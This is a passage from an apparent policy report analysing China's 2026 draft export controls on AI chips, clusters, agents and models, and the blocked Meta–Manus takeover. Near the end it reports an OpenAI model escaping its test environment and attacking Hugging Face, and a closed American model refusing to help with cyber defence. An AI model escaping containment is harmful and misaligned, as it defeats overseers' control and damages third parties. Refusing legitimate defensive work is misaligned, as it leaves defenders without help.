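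More dies would not always mean more finished chips either. McGuire cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Huawei could produce up to 1.5 million AI dies in 2025 but only 200,000 to 300,000 complete chips, because it lacked high-bandwidth memory. In November 2026, Lin still considered memory a tighter bottleneck than advanced manufacturing.

A designer also cannot use the same files to move a chip between TSMC and SMIC, because their process design kits are incompatible. The designer has to rework the layout, pay for new masks, wait for a trial batch and let its customers test the result, which often takes months.

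The American rule of November closed much of the same route, so its effects give a rough idea of what a Chinese restriction might have done. On the day the rule took effect, shares in the AI chip designer Enflame fell 20%, and those of MetaX and Moore Threads fell 15% and 8%. The falls probably reflect worry about manufacturing, because the rule's restrictions on Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad should if anything raise demand for Chinese chips. 财新网 expected domestic foundries and equipment makers to benefit and the companies that train AI models to suffer.

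On this evidence, forcing designers to leave TSMC in 2026 would have been a mistake even for a government determined to build up SMIC, because the extra orders would have had to wait behind existing ones. The case for forcing them to move could become much stronger if new equipment arrives and SMIC has spare advanced capacity, though not before the second half of 2027.

### What the October draft does with chip designs

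The draft did not include the restriction on foreign manufacture described in July. It would restrict the export of some chip technology, but according to Xinhua the automatic licence covers tape-out abroad. A Chinese company could therefore send a restricted design to TSMC almost at once, provided American rules let TSMC accept it. Consistent with this, MOFCOM on 17 November condemned the new American rule for interfering with normal business between Chinese and foreign companies, and threatened countermeasures.

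Token Runner summarises the entry on chip design, coded 266506X, as covering AI chip design at 14nm or below and advanced packaging. Global Times describes it as design technology for 2.5D and 3D AI chips and for 3D flash memory. In a 2.5D chip, several dies sit side by side on a base that connects them, which is how most leading AI processors are joined to their memory. In a 3D chip, the dies are stacked. The two summaries leave some doubt about whether the entry covers an ordinary flat AI chip designed for 7nm, which fits Token Runner's description but not Global Times's.

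Chinese designers may have knowledge of 3D stacking worth protecting. 钛媒体's *国产AI芯片，进击3D堆叠* explains that 2.5D packaging spreads over a single plane and is running out of room for wiring. Stacking shortens the distance between processor and memory, so it can improve performance when Chinese companies cannot get the newest processes or enough high-bandwidth memory. Because they need the technique more than their competitors do, they have more reason to develop it.

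The automatic licence covers manufacture, which may leave part of the July proposal in place. If ByteDance gave a 3D AI chip design to a foreign company such as Qualcomm to finish and sell, it would probably need an ordinary licence, because it would be transferring the design to a business partner rather than just sending it to a manufacturer. The draft would then treat Qualcomm more strictly than TSMC, which makes sense if the worry is foreigners profiting from Chinese designs. If TSMC makes the dies and a company in Malaysia stacks them, the stacking instructions also leave China, and it is unclear whether "manufacture" includes this packaging step.

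The draft does not cover finished chips, so Huawei could sell AI chips to a customer in the Gulf without a technology licence, even if the chips' design was on the restricted list.

### A record of the designs that leave

Even if MOFCOM approves every automatic licence immediately, it will learn which restricted designs go abroad. If applications resemble the current registration form, they will also show who receives each design and for what purpose. After a year of applications, officials could see which AI chip companies depended on Samsung or TSMC and for which products. They could use this to decide who should get scarce manufacturing capacity at SMIC, or to estimate the damage from the next American restriction. They could also begin to delay particular applications, as they could with open-weight releases, and this would bring back the July proposal.

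The record would have large gaps. The entry covers AI chips, so it may not include the phone processors and optical chips that made up much of the remaining advanced work abroad. American rules bar foreign foundries from making many of the designs it does cover. The record would also omit 16nm designs, which fall within the American threshold but not the Chinese one, and chips designed by subsidiaries abroad, which Washington would catch because it goes by the nationality of the parent company.

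It is unclear whether companies currently have to register tape-outs. A designer that orders chips from TSMC keeps ownership of the design but authorises TSMC to use it to make them, which may count as a licence for use abroad. A cautious company would register, but it would find the form's question about value hard to answer because it pays the foreign recipient rather than being paid.

### Bonding technology for memory chips

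The flash-memory part of the entry covers a different situation, in which foreign manufacturers want the Chinese technology for their own products. 3D flash, also called 3D NAND, stores data in many layers of memory cells and is used in phones and solid-state drives. Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), China's largest producer, makes the memory cells and their control circuits on separate wafers, then bonds the wafers so that they connect electrically. This lets it make both wafers at the same time and use the process best suited to each.

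YMTC was the first company to mass-produce 3D flash with this method, according to 虎嗅网's *长江存储IPO，会是“王者归来”序章吗* (2026). It began with 64-layer chips in 2019 and reached 232 layers in 2022, matching the best in the world. At the end of that year, the United States restricted YMTC's access to equipment. By August 2026, YMTC was making 267-layer chips and ranked third in the world by volume, with 14% of shipments, but fifth by revenue.

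Samsung and SK hynix have reportedly agreed to license a Chinese competitor's patents on bonding technology for flash memory. Downing (2026), in *China's draft export rule threatens Samsung and SK hynix's reported patent licensing*, warns that the draft would make such deals depend on Beijing's approval. The draft lists the bonding technology under AI chip design, although flash is not an AI chip, and the entry also covers DRAM, the working memory of computers.

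YMTC might argue that a published patent falls under the draft's exclusion for public technology. That argument would probably fail, because only the owner can grant the right to use a patent, and the Regulations expressly treat licensing one as an export. A licence to Samsung would also fall outside the exception for manufacture abroad, because Samsung would be making its own products. Control over patent licences gives Beijing more influence over foreign chipmakers than the TSMC proposal would have, because a foundry that loses a Chinese order has other customers waiting, while a memory company cannot easily replace a patent it has built its next product around.

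### Large computing clusters

Another entry, 266507X, would restrict the technology for clusters with more than 10,000 accelerator cards, the circuit boards that carry AI chips. Making that many cards work together is difficult because data has to move between them fast enough to keep them busy, and the software has to continue a training run when some fail. Chinese companies have worked hard on these problems because many closely linked weaker chips can partly replace a smaller number of stronger ones.

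Token Runner gives the threshold as a number of cards, regardless of how powerful they are. Huawei's CloudMatrix system links 384 Ascend chips. Counting each chip as one card, 26 of these systems (9,984 cards) fall just below the threshold and 27 (10,368 cards) exceed it. The entry would not cover a cluster of 9,000 much faster Nvidia chips. A seller could also divide a large project into smaller clusters, although it would lose some of the benefit of linking the chips.

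The automatic licence covers computing centres that Chinese companies build and run themselves abroad. If Huawei instead designed a 12,000-card cluster for a Saudi company to own and operate, Huawei would probably need an ordinary licence for the technology, but not for the chips.

For now, few companies are likely to use the automatic licence. In December 2025, McGuire found no evidence that any Chinese company both owned and ran a large AI cluster abroad. Chinese companies have mostly rented foreign capacity. The Economic Observer reports that their planned and existing training clusters abroad totalled nearly 100,000 cards, mainly Nvidia's, before the November rule led some companies to pause or change their projects.

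That rule requires an American licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre that will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies based in China. Morrison Foerster notes that linked data centres count together. An Nvidia H200 scores about 15,800 on this measure, so about 760 of them would reach the limit. A Chinese company planning a 10,000-card centre in Malaysia with Nvidia chips could expect quick permission from Beijing to export its cluster technology, but it would still need Washington's approval for the chips.

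## Foreign takeovers of AI start-ups, and agent technology

A foreign company that buys a start-up gets its software, engineers and data all at once. Export limits on each of these would do little if foreigners could buy the whole company. The proposal to control foreign acquisitions, reported in July, was a response to Meta's purchase of Manus.

### The Manus case

Manus is an AI agent that browses the web, analyses data and writes reports for its users. According to a Chinese disputes lawyer's analysis published by the legal directory Chambers, engineers at founder Xiao Hong's Beijing company, Butterfly Effect, built the early version. A Singapore company of the same name followed in about 2023, well before the product was ready.

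Butterfly Effect launched Manus in March 2025, by invitation only. That spring the company raised $75 million in a round led by the American venture capital firm Benchmark, which got a board seat. In the summer it moved its headquarters and most of its Chinese staff to Singapore and laid off others in China, according to ChinaTechNews' *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). By December it had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco, and annual recurring revenue of more than $100 million.

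On 29 December 2025 Manus announced it was joining Meta. The companies never disclosed the price, which press estimates put at $2 billion to $2.5 billion. On 8 January 2026 MOFCOM said it would assess whether the deal complied with China's rules on technology exports, data transfers, outbound investment and cross-border mergers. In March the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had interviewed two Manus executives and advised them not to leave China for the time being. The newspaper described this as guidance rather than a formal ban, and MOFCOM said it was not aware of the matter.

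In a single sentence on 27 April, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) prohibited foreign investment in Manus and ordered the parties to withdraw the deal (Crellin, 2026, *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*). Meta had said that the purchase "complied fully with applicable law" (ChinaTechNews, 2026, *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal*).

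Meta had already owned Manus for four months when China blocked the acquisition, so it had to separate the two companies, though some accounts describe the deal as only proposed. According to Stan's *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (2026), by June Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems and told staff to phase the product out, while the founders were looking for $1 billion to buy the company back. On 11 August Manus told its users that it was becoming independent of Meta again. It said it would delete the data that certain users had generated since the day of the purchase, and gave them until 23 August to copy it. In early September TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026) reported that the founding team was running the company again.

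Separating the companies could not fully undo the takeover's effects, because Meta's staff still know what they saw in those months. The order also did not require Manus to return to China.

### The legal grounds for the order

The published order cites "laws and regulations" without naming any and gives no reasons. The only legal basis the authorities have confirmed is China's security review of foreign investment, which the NDRC and MOFCOM lead jointly under rules in force since 2021.

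*The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026) explains how the review works. A foreign investor must file before taking control of a Chinese business in certain fields, including key technologies and important internet services. Control means owning more than half of the business, or having enough influence over its decisions, staff, finances or technology. The review has up to three stages, of 15, 30 and 60 working days, and officials may extend the last stage. They can clear the deal, with or without conditions, or prohibit it. If the investor has already bought the business, they can order the investor to sell it.

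These rules do not obviously apply to an American company buying a Singaporean one. The Foreign Investment Law covers investment in China made "directly or indirectly", and the order refers to the Manus "project" instead of naming a company. Chambers infers that officials saw one continuous project, which Chinese engineers had started in Beijing and which had later relocated. On that view, Meta was investing indirectly in a Chinese project. This is a plausible reconstruction, but the order does not explain which assets or people made up the project, or how strong its links to China had to be for the law to apply.

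Zhou thinks export controls, data security and rivalry with the United States also influenced the decision. They probably did, but the export-control argument was legally weak. The catalogue's existing AI entries are narrow, and Chambers concludes that public information is not enough to tell whether they covered any of Manus's technology. MOFCOM never announced a finding under the export, data or outbound investment rules that it had promised to consider.

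The parties could not appeal, because Chinese law makes security review decisions final. The American action against TikTok was much more open. Congress published its reasons for forcing a sale, and the Supreme Court explained in January 2025 why it upheld the law. A year later the dispute ended in a joint venture in which ByteDance kept 19.9%. Founders can learn from the American documents what worried the US government, but they can learn from the Manus order only that moving to Singapore was not enough.

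### Moving abroad before a sale

The practice that worried Beijing is often called "Singapore-washing". Founders set up a holding company abroad, transfer the software and patents to it, move the engineers, and then sell the holding company, so the buyer appears to be acquiring a foreign firm. 荣 quotes a research institute at Fudan University that compared this to taking a bath, in which the company washes off its Chinese identity and comes out foreign.

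Several Chinese rules apply to parts of this process:

| Step | Rule that can apply | Main limit of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Founders set up a holding company abroad | Outbound investment regulation | Detailed rules for individuals were still missing in June 2026 |
| The holding company takes over software and patents | The catalogue | A licence is needed only for listed technology |
| Engineers move abroad or train people there | Outbound investment regulation | Applies only to technology that China prohibits or restricts |
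| User and training data leaves China | Data rules | Mainly important data and personal information |
| A foreign company buys the holding company | Foreign investment review, and the new outbound security review | Both depend on links to China that no rule defines precisely |

The outbound investment regulation, in force since 1 July 2026, is the most important change since the Manus sale. Earlier rules on technology exports dealt mainly with formal transfers, such as assigning a patent or delivering source code. According to Morrison Foerster's *China's ODI Rules Just Changed*, they did not explicitly cover a company that moved its engineers abroad or gave a foreign office access to its development systems. Article 13 of the new regulation explicitly covers both.

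Han Kun explained in a commentary of June 2026 that Article 13 of the regulation creates no new licence and applies only if the technology that engineers take with them is already prohibited or restricted. The Jerusalem Post's description of the regulation as a ban on moving talent abroad in sensitive sectors without approval is therefore too broad. The catalogue still has no general entry for AI agents, so a company like Manus could probably move its team today without breaching Article 13. The October draft would close this gap by adding one.

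Article 15 sets up a security review of investments that Chinese companies and residents make abroad, and of any later sale of them. If a founder living in China sold shares in a Singapore company to Meta, officials could review the sale because the seller was a Chinese investor. They would no longer have to argue that Meta was indirectly investing in China. The review is harder to apply to founders who have emigrated, because the regulation defines investors as companies, organisations and residents in China.

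When Han Kun wrote its commentary, the ministries had not issued rules for this review, and a seller had no formal way to ask for clearance in advance. Morrison Foerster also warns that officials might use Article 15 to reopen deals that have already closed.

The fines are small, at 0.1% to 1% of the amount invested. A company that had put $20 million into its foreign business without approval would pay at most $200,000, which would hardly discourage anyone expecting to sell for $2 billion. The other penalties are far more likely to change a founder's plans. Officials can confiscate illegal gains, force the investor to sell its shares and ban it from investing abroad for up to three years.

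### From the July reports to the October draft

When the Financial Times reported that MOFCOM wanted acquisition controls, China could already block a sale, as it had just shown. But it had no published list where founders could check beforehand which technology they could not sell freely. An export control would provide one, and it would apply to the technology even if officials did not object to a foreigner owning the company.

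The other idea reported in July, limiting who may fund AI start-ups, came from one of Reuters' sources, and the main accounts of the October draft include nothing similar. A foreign fund that buys 15% of a Chinese start-up does not normally take technology out of the country. The foreign investment review could still apply if the fund gained real influence over the company, and a board seat like Benchmark's might contribute to that influence. The United States has also restricted American investment in some Chinese AI companies since January 2025, so a start-up that wants American money already has a reason to leave China. A Chinese limit on foreign funding would give it another reason.

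The law firm Withers says China's securities regulator is pushing companies to list in Hong Kong through "H-shares", which are issued by a company incorporated in China, instead of through a "red chip", whose parent company is offshore. A company that lists through H-shares has no offshore parent for a foreigner to buy.

The October draft affects takeovers in two ways. The announcement's registration requirement already applies when ownership or actual control of listed technology in China passes to a party outside China. Once the ministries adopt the new catalogue, transferring a restricted technology as part of a sale will need a licence.

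The registration duty can apply well before a sale. If founders move their patents from a Beijing company to their own holding company in Singapore, the patents then have a foreign owner, even though the same people are in charge. If an American company later buys the holding company of a start-up that kept its patents in Beijing, the patents have a new controller but the same owner. Ting Peng, a trade lawyer at BZW, said the duty could affect cross-border investments and corporate deals as well as ordinary technology transfers, according to China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026).

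The rule refers to technology in China, so a start-up that moved all its software abroad before 16 October probably has nothing to register.

The future licence may be narrower than registration, because it depends on whether restricted technology leaves China. If a foreign buyer took over a company in Shenzhen but left its software and engineers there, the change of controller would require registration under the current rules, but it is doubtful that anything would have been exported. The ministries could argue that the Regulations define exports to include transfers through investment. Either way, the buyer would face the foreign investment review.

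### The thresholds for agents

The draft's entry for agents has the code 266505X. 荣 reports two sets of tests. An agent technology is restricted if it passes any one of the following:

| Ability | Scale | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Splits a task into a chain of at least 20 subtasks | At least 80% accuracy in splitting the task, and 90% of subtasks succeed |
| Teamwork | At least 60 agents working together at once | Takes no more than twice as long as a single agent, with at least 85% consistency |
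| Tool use | At least 200 third-party tools | Picks the right tool at least 90% of the time, and succeeds at least 90% of the time when combining three or more kinds |

The planning test is easier to pass than it looks. If each of 20 subtasks succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the others, and the agent cannot correct its mistakes, the chance that all of them succeed is:

0.9^20 ≈ 0.12

An agent could therefore be restricted even if it completes only about one long task in eight. To complete half of its long tasks, it would need a success rate of about 96.6% on each subtask. Real agents complete more long tasks than these figures suggest because they can notice some errors and try again, but 90% per subtask is still a modest standard for a technology that China wants to keep.

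The results also depend heavily on what the agent has to do. Booking a flight and repairing a bug in a large program might both take 20 subtasks, but an agent could succeed at 95% of the subtasks in one and 60% in the other. 荣 does not mention a standard set of tasks, and without one a company could choose tasks that put its agent above or below the line. The number of tools is just as easy to change, because many agents can use any tool that has a standard connector. A developer could ship a product with 199 tools and let customers add more.

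An agent's performance also depends on its language model, which another company may have made. Zhou describes Manus's technology as including the ability to coordinate several models. If a start-up switches to a better model made by another company, its agent's success rate may rise from 88% to 92%. The start-up's own code would then become restricted even though it had not changed.

The second set of tests is for systems that make fast decisions in changing situations. An agent must meet all of these conditions:

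- it plans at least 20 steps ahead, or runs at least 10 agents at once;
- it responds within 200 milliseconds and controls at least 10 units;
- it beats 90% of humans on standard game benchmarks.

荣 sees this as a control on technology with military uses, such as directing a group of drones. It could also cover the software Tencent and NetEase developed to play strategy games, though not the games themselves. 荣 expects the first set to mainly affect the agent frameworks of large companies, including Tencent, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. But none of those tests depends on a company's size, and Manus had only about 100 employees when Meta bought it.

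The draft would prohibit the export of agents that reach these performance levels and are "specially or mainly" for highly sensitive uses, such as critical information infrastructure, defence and core government work. "Mainly" is hard to interpret because officials could judge an agent's use by its customers or by its design. For example, a start-up might design a general agent for office work but earn 70% of its revenue from a power-grid operator and two ministries. Exporting that agent would be prohibited if officials judged by customers, but only restricted if they judged by design.

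### A start-up that wants to sell

Suppose a start-up in Shenzhen has an agent that does bookkeeping for exporters. It splits jobs into about 30 subtasks, 93% of which succeed, and its plans are 85% accurate. It uses 150 tools and runs 10 agents at a time. It passes only the draft's planning test, but that is enough to make its technology restricted. An American software company offers $300 million for the start-up's Cayman Islands parent.

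If the parties sign in December 2026, the start-up registers the change of controller and the buyer files for the foreign investment review. Because the founders live in China, officials could also review their sale of the Cayman shares under Article 15. If the start-up holds important data or enough personal information, moving that data to the United States requires a separate approval. Zhou stresses that clearance under the investment review does not settle export control or data questions.

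The three stages of the investment review add up to 105 working days, or about five months. The ministries could adopt the new catalogue in that time, and the announcement does not explain what happens to a sale still in progress. The registration duty already covers unfinished exports, so a contract signed under the old catalogue might not protect the founders.

A sale that began after the catalogue changed would be harder. The parties could not begin substantive negotiations until the province had issued a letter of intent, and MOFCOM has not promised automatic licences for takeovers. The buyer would also want to inspect the source code before agreeing on a price. Sending the code to engineers in California could itself be an export, so the buyer would probably have to send people to Shenzhen to inspect it and return without taking anything home.

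The founders have several ways to change the deal, and the rules treat each differently:

- **Sell only the foreign business.** The American company buys the customers and the brand, and the start-up keeps the software in China and provides it over the internet. MOFCOM does not count online services that run on restricted models as technology exports, and would probably treat agents the same way.
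- **Publish the software first.** This would need only an automatic licence. The buyer would still want the team and the customers, but would pay less because competitors could use the same code.
- **Let the buyer hire the team.** In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the American start-up Inflection AI and licensed its models without buying the company. In a Chinese version of that deal, the licence would fall under the catalogue. The hiring is much less clear. Article 13 applies to investors, and an engineer who resigns and takes a job abroad may not be one.
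- **Start again in Singapore.** The founders could emigrate and write a new agent from nothing. They would still bring what they had learned in Shenzhen, and neither the Manus order nor the regulation explains when experience becomes Chinese technology.

### Effects on founders and investors

The Manus case is still the best-documented example of these rules affecting a deal. Bloomberg Law's *China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Acquisition of AI Firm Manus* (2026) predicted on the day of the order that it would send a chill through China's AI sector. That is a reasonable expectation, but the size of the effect is hard to measure because founders who drop a plan to sell or move do not announce it.

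The greatest danger for buyers is being ordered to give up a start-up's technology after they have paid for it. In a June 2026 note on the outbound regulation, Morgan Lewis warns that the authorities may order this if the start-up moved the technology out of China illegally, even if the seller's contract mentioned no such problem. They may also claim a say in how the new owner uses or develops the technology. A careful buyer will therefore offer less, or refuse to complete the purchase until Beijing has approved it. There was still no formal way to get approval for some offshore sales, so a buyer may instead choose a start-up with no Chinese history.

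Founders who need a foreign buyer lose the most, since large AI companies have other ways to raise money. 荣 reports that Moonshot plans to list in Hong Kong in early 2027, that the video company Kling AI is preparing a listing there worth at least $1 billion, and that DeepSeek's latest funding round has grown to 100 billion yuan. These figures suggest that investors are still willing to fund Chinese AI, but that does little for a company of 30 people that is too small to list and whose most likely buyers are American.

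According to Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on outbound investment* (2026), the government describes the outbound regulation as a way to promote high-quality investment abroad and protect both investors and national security. MOFCOM's spokesperson told Xinhua that companies could still export the vast majority of AI technology freely under the October draft. The Chambers analysis argues more directly that start-ups such as Manus benefit from China's engineers, data and infrastructure and should not hand the results to a large American company as soon as they succeed. It adds that such a company may buy a start-up partly to remove a competitor.

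The point about competition is fair, and regulators elsewhere make it too. But the start-up's engineers and investors also created its value, and the rules give them no compensation if they must refuse the best offer. The case for a published list is stronger. Founders would be better off with known thresholds, even strict ones, than with another one-sentence order. The list would not, however, replace the security review that produced the Manus decision.

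The rules could also drive away the start-ups they are meant to keep in China. A founder who expects trouble selling a Chinese company can move abroad before writing any code. Manus at least spent its first years in Beijing, where it trained engineers and paid salaries. A start-up that begins in Singapore brings China much less of this benefit and leaves Chinese regulators with much less to control.

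## Arguments for and against the controls

Officials gave almost no public reasons for the controls until October, when MOFCOM's spokesperson named two considerations behind the AI entries. The first was keeping AI safe and under human control. The second was encouraging open source and cooperation, which explains the exemptions better than the controls. Chinese academics and foreign analysts have suggested other motives: protecting a technical lead, answering American restrictions and gaining bargaining power. Beijing may well have had all these motives, but they would lead to different rules, so the draft gives some evidence of which mattered most.

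### Protecting a technical lead

Cui Fan, who teaches international trade at a university in Beijing, told Global Times that certain countries restrict China's research while directly or indirectly forcing the transfer of Chinese technology. In his view, regular updates to the catalogue keep foreigners from "cherry-picking" the most advanced results. Rong similarly calls the listed technologies core national assets and says the draft begins a phase in which "technological sovereignty" comes first.

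This argument assumes that China has something foreigners lack, which is only partly true of AI models. BOFIT's *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026), from the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Chinese models were about seven months behind the leading American ones. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put the gap at about three months on 3 December, comparing Kimi K3.1 Pro with the best publicly available closed models. The two estimates use different methods, so they don't show that the gap halved in the autumn. By either estimate, OpenAI has little reason to want the weights of a Chinese model weaker than its own.

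China's clearest lead is in open-weight models, where Chinese developers made four of the five best by BOFIT's count. Export licences can't protect that lead because anyone can already download the existing models, and China would lose the lead if Beijing stopped new releases.

The controls can protect unpublished know-how, such as how to train a large model cheaply or make thousands of weaker chips work together. BOFIT notes that American export restrictions pushed Chinese developers to concentrate on efficiency. An American lab with many more chips could gain even more from the same methods. Protecting know-how is a good argument for the draft and fits what it covers, including solar techniques in which Chinese industry leads the world. Of the 40 additions, 17 concern solar power or biomedicine, which suggests that the revision is not mainly about AI safety or American AI policy.

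Protection of this kind tends to be temporary. Chinese labs have described many of their methods in papers, which the draft exempts, and competitors often work out the rest once they know that a result is possible.

### Answering Washington

American restrictions on chips go back years. In 2026 Washington also began to restrict access to models:

- In June the Commerce Department told Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing national security. It later lifted the restrictions, according to Chan (2026), in *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*.
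- In July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of secretly distilling Fable on an industrial scale to build Kimi K3. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government had found traces of American models in Chinese ones and might impose sanctions, as 华侨网's *美國近200家初創企業聯名上書特朗普* (2026) reported.
- The same month, some Trump administration officials were reportedly trying to limit the use of open models like China's in the United States, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia, other tech giants caution against open-source AI ban in open letter* (2026).
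- On 19 November a new rule tightened limits on the foreign manufacture of Chinese chip designs and on Chinese companies' use of advanced chips abroad.

The distillation charge is weaker than Kratsios made it sound. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, pointed out that the 15 days between Fable's return to public use on 1 July and Kimi K3's launch on 16 July were too few to build a frontier model by distillation alone. Moonshot could still have used some of Fable's answers in the last stage of training. On 27 July MOFCOM called the American threats "AI hegemonism" and said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, but named none.

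Several analysts see the Chinese controls as a counterpart to the American ones. Hsiao (2026) wrote in early July, in *Beijing's rumored AI model debate signals new era of technology controls*, that restricting access to models would mirror Washington's recent moves. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia told Chan that the October draft could be seen as a response to Western "sovereignty requirements" on AI, robotics and telecommunications. Gary Ng, an economist at the French bank Natixis, described a wider fragmentation in which countries are losing access to each other's technology as well as to trade and investment.

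The American order to Anthropic gave Beijing a useful precedent, but it is unlikely to have prompted China's plans because it came in June. State researchers were already testing criteria for the catalogue in March, and 玉渊谭天 reports that the ministries began preparing the draft in the first half of the year. Kratsios also made his accusation after MOFCOM had begun meeting the AI companies. The older chip controls are a more plausible influence.

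Withholding open models would also be a poor way to retaliate. It would do little harm to OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell competing products. Among American companies, it would mainly hurt start-ups like the nearly 200 that wrote to President Trump on 22 July, asking him not to cut off their access to Chinese models. They warned that a ban would put hundreds of companies out of business and leave the market to Anthropic and OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back*.

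Some American politicians might welcome a Chinese restriction. Senator Tom Cotton urged the Commerce Department to act promptly so that the United States could keep its lead in frontier AI and spread its own AI around the world. He noted that for many uses a low price may matter more than capability. If Beijing held back its cheap models, it would remove the competition that worries him. The automatic licence for open releases avoids removing that competition, which suggests that retaliation was not the main purpose of the AI entries.

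### Gaining bargaining power

Officials can trade a restriction away in a negotiation if they have the power to lift it, as the long dispute over TikTok's algorithm showed. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) says the most frequent request from Chinese contacts at the July conference in Shanghai was for the United States to take Chinese companies off its sanctions and export-control lists. They also wanted access to TSMC, which they thought would be easier to obtain than the most advanced chipmaking machines. Beijing could offer export licences in return.

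玉渊谭天, a state-affiliated outlet, describes the control of technology trade as a national capability that should let China intercept particular transfers and have more influence over international rules. This description does not come from the ministries, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the revision is only a routine update.

Open models give China little leverage over Washington, because some American officials want to keep Chinese models out anyway. The controls would also expose China to retaliation. Graylin writes that Chinese labs still train their frontier models largely on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which they use through partners abroad. The American rule of November made this harder, and Washington could tighten it further.

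China has more influence over countries with fewer alternatives. Twenty-nine countries, reportedly including Indonesia, Pakistan and Brazil, signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization on 16 July. MOFCOM's promise of easier exports for the organization's work gives other governments a reason to join. The spokesperson said the revision was not aimed at any country, which can be true even if members get better treatment.

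China and the United States were already negotiating on AI when the draft appeared. In September, they set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for telling each other about incidents, according to Reuters' October report in AsiaOne. Chan also noted that the draft came as these talks were making progress. Neither report connects the draft to anything the negotiators discussed. If MOFCOM had wanted leverage in September, publishing the draft before the talks would have made more sense. The draft could still be useful in later rounds, since the ministries can adjust the thresholds before adopting it.

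### Preventing misuse and loss of control

Zhao Qiuyan, an engineer at a state-run machinery research institute, backed the ministry's safety argument, telling Global Times that listing some AI technologies was a new way to prevent proliferation. Beijing's worry about cyberattacks is credible, given its alarm over Mythos. But how much the draft would do about them depends on how the technology leaves China:

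| What leaves China, and how | Treatment under the draft | Obstacle for a foreign criminal |
|---|---|---|
| Tool for generating malicious code, by any route | Prohibited | No legal way to obtain it |
| Tool for finding software flaws, in a private sale | Ordinary licence | Officials can examine the buyer |
| The same tool, as an open-source release | Apparently an automatic licence | Almost none |
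| Leading general model, as an open-source release | Automatic licence | Almost none |
| Leading general model, through an API | No licence | The provider's own checks |

The third row follows from a literal reading of the spokesperson's statement, which promised automatic licences for open-source releases of AI technology and did not exclude tools that find flaws. The final text may exclude them. If it doesn't, a Chinese security company would need an ordinary licence to sell such a tool to a bank in Singapore, but could release it as open source almost immediately, making it available to criminals anywhere.

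The draft's rules for general models do little to limit the spread of dangerous capabilities. Their main thresholds measure computing power, size and ranking, none of which shows whether a model can help someone attack a power station. A model might be restricted because it is excellent at mathematics, while a smaller one that is better at writing malicious code meets none of the three thresholds.

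The controls also give officials no option between banning an open release and allowing it almost immediately. Suppose a developer wants to publish a strong coding model, and testing shows it can break into poorly protected company networks. If officials decide the model falls under the ban on malicious-code technology, the developer can't publish it at all, but if they decide it is only a restricted general model, an automatic licence lets the developer publish it almost at once. A scheme designed mainly for safety would probably let officials require more tests or better safeguards before release.

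The authorities could still stop a release by reading the malicious-code entry broadly, finding that a developer had used core data or delaying an automatic licence. A private request might be enough, because few Chinese companies would publish a model against their regulator's wishes. But officials would have to recognise in time that the model was dangerous.

It is not clear who would do that. Triolo says the Shanghai AI Laboratory is perhaps China's most capable evaluator of frontier models, but he found little public evidence that it can demand access to a company's model before release. His co-author Graylin reports that Chinese regulators still think of AI safety mainly as controlling information, and that labs treat it as compliance. Triolo is more optimistic. He calls Xi's conference remarks on safety groundbreaking and sees a network of competent testing institutions taking shape.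 Both can be right, since China may be learning how to test models before it gives the testers any authority.

Export controls are especially ill-suited to preventing loss of control, because an AI system that stops obeying its operators may do so inside the laboratory that built it. Around the time of the conference, an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. No export rule would have prevented that. A control on weights can at most keep a model away from foreigners who might remove its safeguards or run it carelessly, and the automatic licence removes much of that benefit.

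The same incident supports the argument that openness can improve safety. According to Loke, who also co-wrote the report, Hugging Face's defenders used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 after a closed American model refused to help with cyber defence. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues that outsiders can examine open models, find their weaknesses and build defences, according to the Chinese edition of Global Times. He also thinks a world that relied on a single model would be very fragile. The Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* argues that American restrictions on Chinese open models would stop American researchers from testing them without making the models disappear.

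玉渊谭天 goes further, arguing that a safety test costs far less than training, so many institutions can check a model that only a few could build. That is true, but nobody can recall the weights if someone finds a serious danger after publication. Cheap testing is therefore a good reason to test before release, and a licence granted almost immediately leaves no time for that.

There may be little time to fix this. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open models were six to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). If that gap holds, around the turn of the year open models will match the abilities that closed models had in June 2026, probably before the new catalogue takes effect. The ban on malicious-code tools is a sensible measure against proliferation. But safety explains little of the draft's treatment of general models,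 because the route with the fewest checks also gives criminals the most freedom.

### What open weights have won

Chinese developers have a lot to lose from limits on open releases. 华侨网 reports that Chinese models accounted for nearly 60% of the tokens American companies used through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. *中国开放权重与美国AI产业* (张颖, 2026) puts the peak Chinese share of American use at 46%. Neither figure covers the whole American market, because many large companies buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. 张颖 also cites an 80% figure from the venture capital firm a16z, but it covers only start-ups that build on open models and pitched to the firm. Chinese models are popular with cost-conscious developers, but these figures don't show that most American AI products depend on them.

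According to BOFIT, developers give away their models' weights to attract users and hope to earn money later from cloud services and support. Profits are still weak. Graylin says Chinese customers pay little for text models, so labs increasingly rely on revenue from abroad for growth. This makes foreign users more valuable to the labs than download counts alone would suggest.

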